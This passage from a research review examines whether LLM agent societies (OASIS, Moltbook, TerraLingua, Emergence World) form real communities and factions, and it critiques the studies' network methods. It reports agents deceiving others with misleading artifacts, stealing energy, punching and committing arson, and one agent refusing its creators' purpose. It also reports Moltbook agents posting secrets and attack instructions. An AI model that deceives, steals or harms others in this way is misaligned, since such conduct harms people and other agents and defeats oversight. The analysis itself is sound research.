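Yang and colleagues mapped the new follow links in the million-agent run and saw clusters, but they did not measure them. Some clustering was to be expected, because the researchers had initially connected ordinary agents to well-known accounts through shared interests such as sports, and the feed recommended posts that matched each agent's interests. Ordinary agents also had only a 1 percent chance of becoming active at each of 60 steps, so about 55 percent of them would never have done anything.

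*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) ran 13,835 agents on OASIS for 20 steps to compare ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Moving news higher in the feed worked best, and adding more news had an effect in the same direction as in a study with people. That agreement is useful evidence that such agents can predict how users react to a feed, but the study did not test whether groups of agents behave like groups of people.

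Another OASIS experiment came closer to collective action. Yang and colleagues gave some Reddit comments a single dislike at the start, then let agents vote. People in an earlier study had tended to correct an unfair dislike, but the agents added more dislikes. In a log, these votes could easily be mistaken for a coordinated attack, though each agent may only have been reacting to the score it saw.

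## Moltbook: communities on a social network for AI agents

On Chirper, OASIS and similar platforms, a single company or research team ran all the agents. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, lets anyone connect an agent that runs on their own computer. It works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment, vote and follow one another, while people are only supposed to watch. The site let a very large number of agents with different owners mix freely, but outsiders can't see the agents' prompts and often can't tell whether an agent wrote a given post.

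### How agents join and why they post

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language-model agent active on its owner's machine. The owner describes the agent's personality in one text file and installs Moltbook as a "skill", which is another text file. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the skill file instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. *Form Without Function* gives the interval between checks as 30 minutes, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which covers Moltbook's first two weeks, gives it as four hours or more.

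The site's instructions advise agents to "be the friend who shows up" and suggest topics, such as something the agent helped "your human" with that day. An agent that writes fondly about "my human" may therefore be following those instructions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these files between 27 January and 9 March. New posting limits changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist around 1 March halved the number of posts per day. The files therefore largely determined the volume of activity on Moltbook, if not its content.

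### Growth, a security hole and a long decline

By 2 February, less than a week after opening, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 2.6 million by 12 February. Registrations are a poor measure of how many agents took part. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The database also contained the keys that software needs to post from an agent's account. According to Li, the news site 404 Media then found that people could use this flaw to post as any agent. As a result, nobody can be sure that an agent wrote any particular post from those first days.

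Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The launch rush was already over by then. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) tracked the site until 6 October and counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and had fallen by more than 90 percent by October. The site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day. Spam bots had flooded a small number of threads, which held about half of all the comments the team had stored, and the team excluded those threads from its analysis.

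### What the networks look like

Most maps of who interacts with whom on Moltbook use data from its first two weeks. In the table, reciprocity is the share of links that the other agent returned, as when two agents comment on each other's posts.

| Study | Period and agents | What counts as a link | Modularity | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February; 17,417 | Comment or reply | Higher than in rewired networks | Low |
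| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February; 9,999 | Posting in the same submolt | 0.65 | Not applicable |
| Price and colleagues | Same dates; 14,067 | Comment on a post | 0.30 | 1.0% |
| Li | 27 January–10 February; 22,620 | Comment on a post | Not given | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March; about 120,000 | Interaction with another agent | Not given | 3.3% |

The low reciprocity is the most consistent result. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 22 to 60 percent for human platforms. Their figure for Moltbook is higher than those from other studies of the site, possibly because a longer window gives agents more time to return a comment.

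The modularity scores are harder to compare. Price and colleagues doubled the resolution parameter, which lowers the score of any given division. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) gives a score of 0.352 and calls the division relatively weak, but its other figures imply a network of only about 380 agents. Hou and Ji's result is the most informative because they compared the real network with rewired ones. The real network's communities were also more equal in size than those in the rewired networks.

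Hou and Ji also found more clustering than in the rewired networks, so two agents linked to the same third agent were more often linked to each other. However, when they counted patterns among groups of three agents in a random sample of 5,000, most connected patterns, including closed triangles, were rarer than expected by chance. The two results seem incompatible, so the clustering is weaker evidence of close-knit groups than the modularity is. Li, Ma and colleagues, who used 122,438 posts from before 4 February, also describe tight local neighbourhoods in a sparse network with prominent hubs.

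Attention was very unequal on every measure. In Hou and Ji's data, a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all comments and replies. Votes were even more concentrated. Price and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent has everything. The top 1 percent of accounts had received 97 percent of upvotes. Popular agents rarely had a circle of mutual contacts. None of the 20 accounts that ranked highest for attracting comments was among the 20 that ranked highest for giving them.

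The figures from Price and colleagues need some caution because returned comments are easy to miss in their sample. It contains 20,040 posts, fewer than a sixth of the number that Li, Ma and colleagues had for a shorter period, and at most 100 comments per post.

### Why some studies find communities and others find none

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of links. When Price and colleagues linked agents that posted in the same submolt, 65 percent of the links stayed inside communities. But about 88 percent of posting agents used a single submolt, usually the general one, so this network mainly shows where agents posted. The researchers also linked commenters to the authors they commented on. That network is closer to what "faction" means, since it at least records one agent responding to another. Agents commented all over the site, and only 30 percent of these links stayed inside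 communities.

The studies also use "community" in different senses. Hou and Ji use it in the network sense, while Zerhoudi and colleagues mean a submolt. They asked whether each submolt kept to its subject, and most did not. In 92.5 percent of submolts, every topic on the site appeared in roughly equal proportions, and 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their own profile. An earlier analysis by Lin and colleagues had found clear thematic communities, but Li, Ma and colleagues note that it looked at the descriptions agents had written. Both findings can be true, since agents founded forums with distinct themes and then posted much the same mixture of topics in most of them.

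Hou and Ji's communities could still reflect when agents were active rather than whom they preferred. Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between two agents began with a comment on a new post that few others had upvoted, which suggests that agents mostly responded to whatever was at the top of their feed. Many accounts were also active very briefly, with a median of two and a half minutes between first and last action in the data from Price and colleagues. Agents active in the same hour would have seen and commented on the same posts, so a community search could easily group them together. Rewired networks don't correct for this because they ignore timing. A better null model would swap links only between comments made within the same hour or so. If the communities disappeared under that test, they were probably just groups of agents that had been online at the same time.

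### Do agents respond to one another?

Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook as having the form of a social network without the function. In 85.6 percent of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4 percent, the author of the post never commented. The median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds, which suggests that automatic responders were monitoring the site for new posts.

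Most of those threads were tiny, however. The median thread had two commenters, and a thread with one comment is flat by definition. The team's crawler also missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, excluded spam, and found that just 13.2 percent were entirely flat. Even in these discussions, the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels and hardly grew as more agents joined.

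Zerhoudi and colleagues report that comments share very little vocabulary with the posts they answer, giving the overlap as 0.69 percent in one place and 3.2 percent in another. They divide the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a post has 100 distinct words and a comment has 20, five of which also appear in the post, the overlap is 5/115, or about 4 percent. Low overlap is therefore to be expected when short comments answer longer posts, even if the comments are entirely on topic.

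Their test of argument is more useful. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of the pairs of comment and post. Some of these comments could be welcomes, jokes or questions, which respond to a post without arguing. Open disagreement made up only 0.01 percent of all relations. Downvotes were also rare. De Marzo and colleagues found that they made up 0.31 percent of votes over eight months.

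Moltbook has so little conflict that it is a poor place to look for rival camps, and most of its groups have never faced a disagreement that could break them up.

### Influence and norms

If communities shape their members, agents should become more like the agents they interact with. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in several ways in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, using numerical representations of each post's meaning.

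First, they split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it. Next, they took blocks of ten posts by one agent and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the highest-scoring posts in the block than to the lowest-scoring ones. The result was the same when they shuffled the scores. Finally, they compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

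These tests are careful, but the one on feedback may have had little chance of finding an effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of posts received no upvotes, so many blocks of ten would contain mostly ties, and the "best" and "worst" posts would hardly differ. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites contrary work, which concluded that agents did shift towards the kinds of content that earned upvotes.

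The study also covers only about the first three weeks. On Chirper, agents showed no clear influence from the accounts they followed until week 33. Moltbook's agents may also have needed more time, or a better memory, since a conversation can't change an agent later if the agent can't retrieve it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the platform's features. Both could be right about different agents, since owners configure their own.

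No lasting leaders appeared either. Li, Li and Zhou identified the agents whose influence in the comment network was far above the rest each day. There were always fewer than ten, and they changed from day to day. Some agents had received enormous numbers of upvotes, but when the researchers posted questions asking who the site's influential figures were, the answers did not agree, and some referred to accounts or posts that did not exist.

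The evidence that agents enforced norms is weak. Manik and Wang, whose study Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise, found that about 18 percent of 39,026 posts contained language urging other agents to do something, yet toxic replies were rare. They suggest that agent communities regulate themselves, but the replies could also be polite because companies trained the models to be polite. Agents rarely used the tools they had to act against those who broke a rule. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and passwords and other secrets that agents had posted stayed up, along with instructions for cyberattacks.

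### Crustafarianism and the manifestos

Moltbook became famous because, within days of its launch, agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and invented a secret language. The religion, Crustafarianism, used crustaceans and moulting as images for memory and identity. Li traced it to a post on the evening of 29 January that announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." The first anti-human manifesto in Li's data followed about four hours later.

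Estimates of the religion's size depend on which words researchers count as religious. Price and colleagues searched for 26 terms, including "faith" and "sacred", and found at least one in 14.3 percent of posts on 29 January and 3.5 percent on 8 February. Li used narrower keywords for Crustafarianism, which appeared in 0.51 percent of posts before the site's outage at the start of February and 0.18 percent afterwards. At those rates, fewer than 1,200 of the 226,938 posts in Li's data mentioned it. Anti-human manifestos were rarer, falling from 0.43 to 0.06 percent. Because one agent can write many posts, these percentages don't show how many agents wrote about either subject.

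Price and colleagues mention members posting sermons, testimonials and disputes over doctrine. Li found that about 91 percent of the material on the religion and the other viral themes appeared in top-level posts rather than replies, and concludes that accounts were broadcasting it. That overstates the case, because Li collected every post but only 11.6 percent of comments. Price and colleagues found religious language about as often in comments as in posts, so agents probably also used it when replying to each other.

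Language models easily reply in kind, for example by taking a prophet seat when a post offers one, and this fits the role-play reading well. As in Project Sid, shared vocabulary alone does not make a religious faction. Members of a faction would comment on one another's posts more often than on other posts in their feeds at the same time, or keep supporting the church after the rest of the site lost interest. The published studies don't report such comparisons.

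Price and colleagues see the religion as one of several templates that came and went. As religious language declined, posts about cryptocurrency and entries for a programming contest replaced it. Copying what is currently popular would produce this pattern without any organised movement, and De Marzo and colleagues also attribute much of the site's behaviour to copying.

### How much of it did people write?

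Li argues that people were behind most of the viral themes and tries to detect their influence from the timing of posts. Agents that follow the checklist should post at regular intervals, while people will tell their agents to post at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Accounts scoring below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 percent of 9,838 accounts were autonomous and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

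The method has a basic problem because the checklist lets agents decide whether to post. If an agent posts at each check independently with probability *p*, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at one check in five scores 0.89 without any human intervention. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks. Outages also distort the score. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.45, which would make it "human-influenced" unless the analysis leaves out the long gap.

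Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing, but they attribute it to scripts rather than people. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is faster than a person can type. An irregular account may therefore belong to a person, a script or an ordinary agent that often has nothing to post.

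Li tests the method mainly against the outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours afterward, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But the dates of the outage are uncertain. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, yet the start and end times given for it, on 31 January and 3 February, are 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Hou and Ji downloaded their data that morning.

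Li also treats a theme's decline after the outage as evidence that people had been sustaining it. However, the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's instructions, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than Crustafarianism's 2.9. A drop of that size therefore cannot show whether people promoted a theme or the instructions suggested it.

So the 54.8 percent figure is not a good estimate of how much people interfered. Still, nobody has shown that any of these movements began without a person's involvement. For several days, people could post as any agent, and owners could always tell their own agents what to write. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site.

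The evidence for coordinated accounts is much stronger. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, 32 percent of those in Li's initial collection, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. In a log, this would look like several agents acting together on a target. Li thinks one person probably ran all four, but says their comments were too varied to be sure. Scripts that work through the newest posts in the same order would also comment within seconds of one another. *The Moltbook Files* mentions reports of coordinated swarms that stole access keys, which would be more serious joint action, but one owner directing many accounts could leave the same traces.

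The flood does not explain the low reciprocity or the shallow threads. Hou and Ji's data end three days before it, and in the data from Price and colleagues the median daily reciprocity was already only 0.57 percent in the days up to 3 February. De Marzo and colleagues found shallow threads even after removing spam, in eight months of data that continue long after Wiz reported the security hole.

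The evidence for communities is weaker. Owners have registered an average of 88 agents each, so a tight cluster may be one person's collection. Among the 100 best-connected agents in the posting network, Price and colleagues found a close group of 14 accounts with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, all promoting a cryptocurrency called Nano in the same few submolts. This is the closest any of the network studies came to finding an organised campaign. The 14 agents could have found a common cause, but it is at least as likely that one Nano enthusiast owns all the accounts. Researchers could test this across the whole site by merging each owner's agents into a single node and searching for communities again. Li already had data on the X accounts that control the agents, so much of the information needed exists.

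## TerraLingua: groups, rules and rival manifestos in a survival world

In *TerraLingua*, a world that researchers at Cognizant AI Lab (part of a large IT services company) and the University of Texas presented in 2026, agents can starve or be robbed by their neighbours, and all eventually die of old age. On Moltbook, by contrast, an agent could found a church and forget it within the hour without losing anything. TerraLingua's agents also leave texts behind, which in some runs included orders, charters and calls to resist.

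Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. An agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses 1 unit each step, and dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Food typically provides 10 units. At each step the agent can move, give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, have a child, or create or handle an artifact. It can also send a message to everyone in view without using energy. Having a child uses 50 units of the parent's energy, and the child inherits the parent's personality with small random changes.

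An artifact is a piece of text left in a cell, and its author can make it permanent. An agent can read, edit, move or destroy it only while standing in the same cell or carrying it. Agents keep only a short note from one step to the next, so their knowledge can outlive them only through artifacts, messages or their children.

All agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model from early 2025. In the prompt, the team told the agents that they had no set goal and could explore, cooperate, compete or fight. The prompt also listed seven personality scores, including one for dominance, which the team added partly to offset chat models' tendency to cooperate. The team ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

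| Condition | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Core | Scarce, clustered food; one past step in the prompt; free, readable artifacts |
| Long memory | As core, but with the last 20 steps in the prompt |
| No personality | As core, but without personality scores |
| No motivation | As core, but the prompt gives only the rules of the world |
| Creative | As core, but the prompt urges agents to innovate |
| Artifact cost | As core, but each artifact costs 10 units of energy |
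| Inert | As core, but agents cannot read or reuse artifacts |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food and the last 20 steps in the prompt |

### What a neighbour is worth

An agent's starting energy covers half its maximum lifespan. It needs about five items of food to live out the other half, and another five to have a child. Giving a neighbour 5 units can therefore shorten the giver's life by five steps. Theft is even more serious because, unlike in *Artificial Leviathan*, the victim cannot resist, and a thief may take everything the victim has. In one published example, an agent with a high dominance score took 10 units from a neighbour and then 20 more, a total of three fifths of an agent's starting energy.

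Belonging to a group can therefore affect whether an agent survives, which it cannot do on a chat platform, because neighbours can keep a starving agent alive or kill it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) compares several systems with this property, including one in which four agents lose power every turn and can prolong one another's lives by coordinating transfers. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua as valuable because it combines such feedback from the environment with social contact and a lasting world.

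However, how much a gift shortens the giver's life depends on the giver's age. An agent with 30 units of energy and five steps left can give away 25 units without dying sooner. Some agents did give energy away just before dying, with a farewell message. These gifts are poor evidence of loyalty, even though they look generous. A better measure would count only gifts from agents that had fewer units of energy than steps left.

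One pair comes close to a small coalition. Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes two agents, being6 and being13, that wrote a collaboration agreement at step 18. Over 39 steps they made 13 transfers totalling 74 units and never robbed each other. The transfers took up about a sixth of the turns they could have spent walking towards food.

It is less clear that the pact helped them. Passing energy back and forth does not create more of it, so the pact could help only if the partner with more energy gave to the one running low. The lab's automated observer concluded that mutual aid had sustained both agents longer than either could have lasted alone. That conclusion would need evidence that gifts went to the partner in greater need, or that such pairs outlived similar agents without a pact.

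### How families and enemies become communities

To find larger groups, the team built a network from each run's records. Every interaction between two agents added to the weight of their link:

- being in view of each other: 0.1
- a message: 0.5
- a gift of energy: 1
- a theft of energy: −1
- an exchange of artifacts: 5
- a parent-child relationship: 10

The team then dropped the minus signs, reasoning that conflict is also a social tie, and used label propagation to search for overlapping communities. This is reasonable for studying who affects whom, but the resulting communities don't reliably show who is on whose side.

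Suppose Ada has a child, Ben, who walks away and never meets her again. Their link has a weight of 10. Cleo and Dov exchange eight messages and three gifts, so their link has a weight of 7. Eve and Finn never speak but rob each other nine times, so theirs has a weight of −9, or 9 in absolute value. By absolute value, the two enemies have a stronger link than the two friends, and the parent and child have the strongest.

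The result also depends on whether the signs are removed before or after the interactions are added up, which the description of the method does not make entirely clear. In one core run, being11 and being14 robbed each other and then exchanged warnings. Their six published messages mention three thefts. If the signs are kept during the addition, the thefts count as −3 and the messages as +3, so the total is 0 and the feud almost vanishes from the network. If the signs are removed first, the total is 6, the same as for six gifts.

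Communities can also contain agents that never lived at the same time. If Ada arrives at step 0 and has Ben at step 90, and Ben has Cleo at step 180, Ada has been dead for at least 80 steps when Cleo is born. Two links of 10 each still connect them through Ben. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it to human communities that outlast their members. The comparison fits a shared tradition, but Ada and Cleo cannot have been partners in a coalition.

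Giving parenthood a heavy weight tends to put relatives in the same group whether or not they help one another. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues built in a family effect more directly in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by telling agents that genetic dissimilarity makes aggression more likely. TerraLingua's prompt contains no such instruction, so a preference for kin would be a more interesting finding there. A test would need to leave parent-child links out of the network and compare gifts to relatives with gifts to equally close but unrelated agents.

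### Shared texts, isolation and plenty

On average, 41 percent of agents in a community read a given artifact from it, compared with 6 percent of agents outside it. In one group, agents wrote exploration guides that cited earlier guides, and only members used them. In these texts, the agents also assigned roles by personality, with curious agents exploring and anxious ones looking after safety.

Communities therefore had their own bodies of writing, but this need not reflect loyalty. Agents have to reach an artifact to read it, and agents that live near one another are more likely to reach the same artifacts and to end up in the same community. The outsiders may include agents that died before anyone wrote the text. Exchanging artifacts also adds 5 to the link between two agents, so the communities are partly defined by the sharing that the comparison measures. A fairer comparison would use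 outsiders that passed equally close to the artifact while it existed.

When agents could not read artifacts, the team found an average of 16.6 communities, the most of any condition. The researchers conclude that shared texts hold larger groups together. Division of labour and collective memory were also weakest in this condition, which supports this conclusion. But removing artifacts also removes a heavily weighted kind of link from the network, so the scoring may explain some of the fragmentation.

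The runs also differed in length. Populations with unreadable artifacts lasted 2,251 steps on average, more than 22 full lifespans, compared with 1,671 steps in the core condition. A longer run has more generations and more pairs of agents that could never have met, which by itself could produce more communities and a sparser network. Comparing windows of equal length would largely remove this problem.

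These survival figures also give some reason to doubt that the groups' writings brought a joint gain. If shared guides and rules helped a population survive, making them unreadable should have shortened the runs, but it did not. The researchers suggest that agents coped better without readable artifacts because they had less to process. Artifacts may have helped some groups and distracted others, and five runs are too few to tell.

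In the abundance condition, where food was plentiful, communities had the highest rates of aggression, punishment and displays of dominance, and their populations lasted only 419 steps on average. About 68 percent of interactions stayed inside communities, compared with roughly 92 percent in the core condition. The researchers suggest that agents with less pressure to survive turned to defending territory.

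That explanation may be right, but the condition also gave agents a longer memory. The long-memory condition with scarce food is therefore the better comparison, and its populations lasted 755 steps. The aggression finding also depends on the measure. In the analysis of individual agents, aggression was highest when artifacts were unreadable (0.12 tags per agent, against 0.093 with plentiful food). Agents in that condition also took energy far more often than in any other. Agents with plentiful food gave energy unusually often, as did those with a long memory. They met one another more, so they had more opportunities for both gifts and theft. Dividing thefts by encounters would show whether plentiful food made agents more hostile or only made them meet more often.

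### Orders, manifestos and a new threat

The most striking political exchange took place late in one run, entirely through artifacts:

- **Step 2603:** A "command beacon" orders all beings to report to a hub at position (0,6) and threatens those who refuse.
- **Step 2612:** A "command mandate" repeats the order and adds a second hub.
- **Step 2664:** A declaration of autonomy encourages agents to pursue their own goals and collaborate freely.
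- **Steps 2680 and 2699:** Two further texts repeat this appeal, promising innovation, independence and mutual prosperity.
- **Step 2707:** A "final" freedom manifesto declares that "Mandates are outdated."
- **Step 2790:** A new mandate threatens destruction for collaboration without authorisation.

Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) likens such exchanges to early conflicts over government. The dispute outlived its participants, as later agents took up what earlier ones had left in writing. No agent lives more than 100 steps, so the dates show that whoever wrote the final manifesto was born after the beacon appeared, and whoever issued the last threat was not alive for the first.

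They may have inherited a real conflict or read a dramatic text and continued it. The freedom manifestos closely follow the agents' prompt, which includes the phrase "free to choose your own goals" and lists cooperation among the options. The prompt also mentions fighting, and some agents had personalities described as assertive and controlling. Both sides therefore had material to draw on from the start, although nobody told the agents to write manifestos.

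The order was also hard to carry out because agents see positions relative to themselves, so (0,6) means "six cells north of here". An agent that read the beacon where it was written could have found the hub, but one that carried the beacon elsewhere would have gone to the wrong place. The mandate's (0,6) would also be a different cell from the beacon's unless both were written in the same spot. A working headquarters would have needed a fixed landmark.

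### Whether anyone acted on the words

The researchers write that rules and ideological texts were rare but had a disproportionate influence on groups. Their published results do not show how many agents reported to the hub, whether anyone punished those who stayed away, or whether readers of the manifestos left a group. By contrast, agents in the Minecraft colony that Y Combinator ran visibly deferred to their de facto leader, asking for approval.

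Researchers could use the movement records to check whether the beacon worked. If it did, agents that read it should have walked north more often than agents that crossed the same cell before it existed. To test the threat, researchers could compare how much energy obedient and disobedient readers later lost to theft.

In other runs, agents did act on what they read. Cognizant describes one in which agents repeatedly edited a vague warning about unknown dangers until it claimed that all food areas were fatal. Agents spread the warning, collected less food and starved even though food was plentiful. This shows that artifacts can strongly influence what agents do, but it counts against the strategic reading, because the agents could have learned that food was safe by eating once.

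A conflict between two named factions did similar harm. At step 0, one agent claimed territory and demanded obedience. Within five steps, two rivals made their own claims, and by step 29 a "peace alliance" had written a founding charter. The two sides captured and recaptured an artifact called alliance_marker 31 times. For about 70 steps, agents devoted most of their activity to manifestos and did little feeding or reproducing.

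The agents neglected food to fight over the marker, but holding it brought no material advantage, because artifacts cannot block a path, guard food or injure anyone. This fits the role-play reading better than the strategic one, unless the marker determined who received help or protection. Opposed camps with stable members would count as factions if members also favoured one another, for example in their gifts.

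The best candidate for a larger coalition is a community that shared energy for more than 35 generations under rules set out in a text called CollaborationStrategy01. When one agent spread misleading artifacts, others destroyed the artifacts, repeated the original rules and took energy from the offender, and the group survived. The motive for the punishment is less clear, because the punisher keeps the energy it takes and so can gain from enforcing the rules. If the same agents also robbed members who had done nothing wrong, their stated aim of discouraging disruption was probably an excuse.

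Individual agents could also use artifacts strategically. One wrote that food was sparse to the south, and said in its private reasoning that it hoped to mislead others and clear its own path. This is stronger evidence of strategy than a public manifesto, because the agent stated the consequence it expected and chose an action that served it.

### An observer made from another language model

Most of the group findings come from the AI Anthropologist, an automated observer that reads the logs after a run and cannot influence the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyzed the agents and groups. It tagged coalitions, leaders, punishment and so on, then checked its tags against the logs. For groups, it had to support each event with at least one exact quotation, and each longer pattern with two from different steps. Its instructions also stated that members of the same community were not necessarily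 friendly.

These safeguards make invented events less likely, but the interpretation can still be wrong. In one of the team's examples of agents explicitly forming a coalition, an agent greets two neighbours and says "I'm ready to collaborate and explore." This is an offer that neither neighbour had yet accepted. In another example, an agent took 20 units and announced that it was asserting dominance. If it had said it was hungry, the same theft might have received a different tag.

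The observer had instructions to merge similar events into one entry, so the tag counts do not measure the number of events either. A community with 50 thefts could receive the same number of aggression tags as one with five.

The researchers say they compared the observer's analyses with human assessments, but they don't report how often the two agreed. An audit by the same model is a weaker check, since the model may repeat its own misunderstanding. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) give some reason for concern in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*. They tested seven models on 121 features of rituals in 567 texts and found them well below the level needed for reliable use, with long texts and ambiguous concepts especially difficult. TerraLingua's group logs were sometimes so long that the team had to split them, and "hierarchy" is an ambiguous concept.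 The comparison is limited, though, because game logs record some events, such as energy transfers, as facts.

Researchers could take advantage of this by giving the observer the logs with all messages and artifact texts removed. Alliances it still detected from gifts, thefts and movement would be much more convincing.

### The open world

On 22 July 2026 the lab opened a persistent version of the world to the public. Visitors to *TerraLingua* choose an agent's name, personality, underlying model and motivational prompt, and can plant artifacts. One agent, called bad_troll, robbed a newborn agent and boasted about it. Because visitors have this influence, groups in this version are less clearly the agents' own creation.

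Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes much larger movements than the original experiments produced. The lab planted a joke scripture about getting noticed by language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded its six commandments into more than 2,550 practices. A rival faction of 675 "Destroyers" then eliminated 98.6 percent of the accumulated scripture. This is better evidence of collective action than the freedom manifestos because these agents changed the world as well as writing about it.

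Another text included an instruction for every reader to copy it into each artifact they made, and 128 agents in seven family trees copied it into 587 artifacts. The agents measurably obeyed a written instruction, although copying a sentence takes very little effort. A third movement promoted breeding quotas, and some agents wrote manifestos against them. One agent wrote that its creators had made it to breed and that it refused, but it is unclear from the account whether agents that read such refusals later had fewer children.

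Cognizant says nobody suggested the quotas or the backlash. Checking this for any of the movements would require the founding agents' prompts, since one visitor's instruction could shape a whole lineage. Parents also name their children, so hundreds of agents with "Destroyer" in their names could be one large family. Grouping agents by founder and owner would show how many of the 675 joined the faction independently.

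## Emergence World and AI Village: frontier models living together for weeks

TerraLingua's original experiments ran on a single small model, so they could not show how much a society depends on the model behind its agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns run in spring 2026 by Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses. Each town had the same ten characters, map and rules, and the model was the only planned difference. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The runs lasted up to 15 days in real time.

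### A town where agents vote on each other's income

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents pitch their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away, or steal up to ten from an agent standing nearby. Since income depends on other agents' votes, two agents that always back each other's pitches should do better than two that vote on merit, which gives agents a material reason to form blocs.

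Agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, hugging, publishing blogs and searching the internet. They can also punch one another, steal, and set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. A five-article constitution governs each town. If 70 percent of the agents agree, they can add articles, create new agents or permanently remove existing ones.

The prompts and tool descriptions described violence, theft and arson as crimes, but nothing in the town punished them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that agents could report a crime at the police station, but that the report had no effect.

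### What happened in the five towns

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's web report, and most of the rest from the paper.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Votes on proposals | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
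| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Many, with approval near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | None | 0 |

Press accounts contain a few small errors. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports that all 332 votes in the Claude town were in favour, but about 325 were. Euronews (2026) lists three models in the mixed town, but there were four.

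The company's own documents contain more serious discrepancies. The paper's breakdown of crimes by agent adds up to 237 for the mixed town, but the web report gives 352. The paper also lists 28 arsons for one agent in a table and 56 in the text. Civic participation was highest in the Claude town according to the web report, but in the mixed town according to the paper. The differences between towns are large enough to remain despite these discrepancies, but the exact figures for the mixed town are unreliable.

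Crime did not determine which towns survived. Agents can die only by running out of energy or losing a removal vote, so no punch or fire killed anyone directly. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they did too little to stay alive. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in fifteen days and all survived. That is about 46 crimes a day, roughly the same rate as in the Grok town, which became notorious for violence and had 183 crimes in four days. As a share of all agent actions, crime was slightly more common in the Gemini town (5.3 percent) than in the Grok town (4.6 percent).

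The timing of the agents' crimes doesn't fit well with the researchers' view, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start. Anchor hit back at once, and five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day. Crimes in the Gemini town accumulated at a nearly constant rate, which doesn't suggest a gradual change in character either.

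### Mira and Flora

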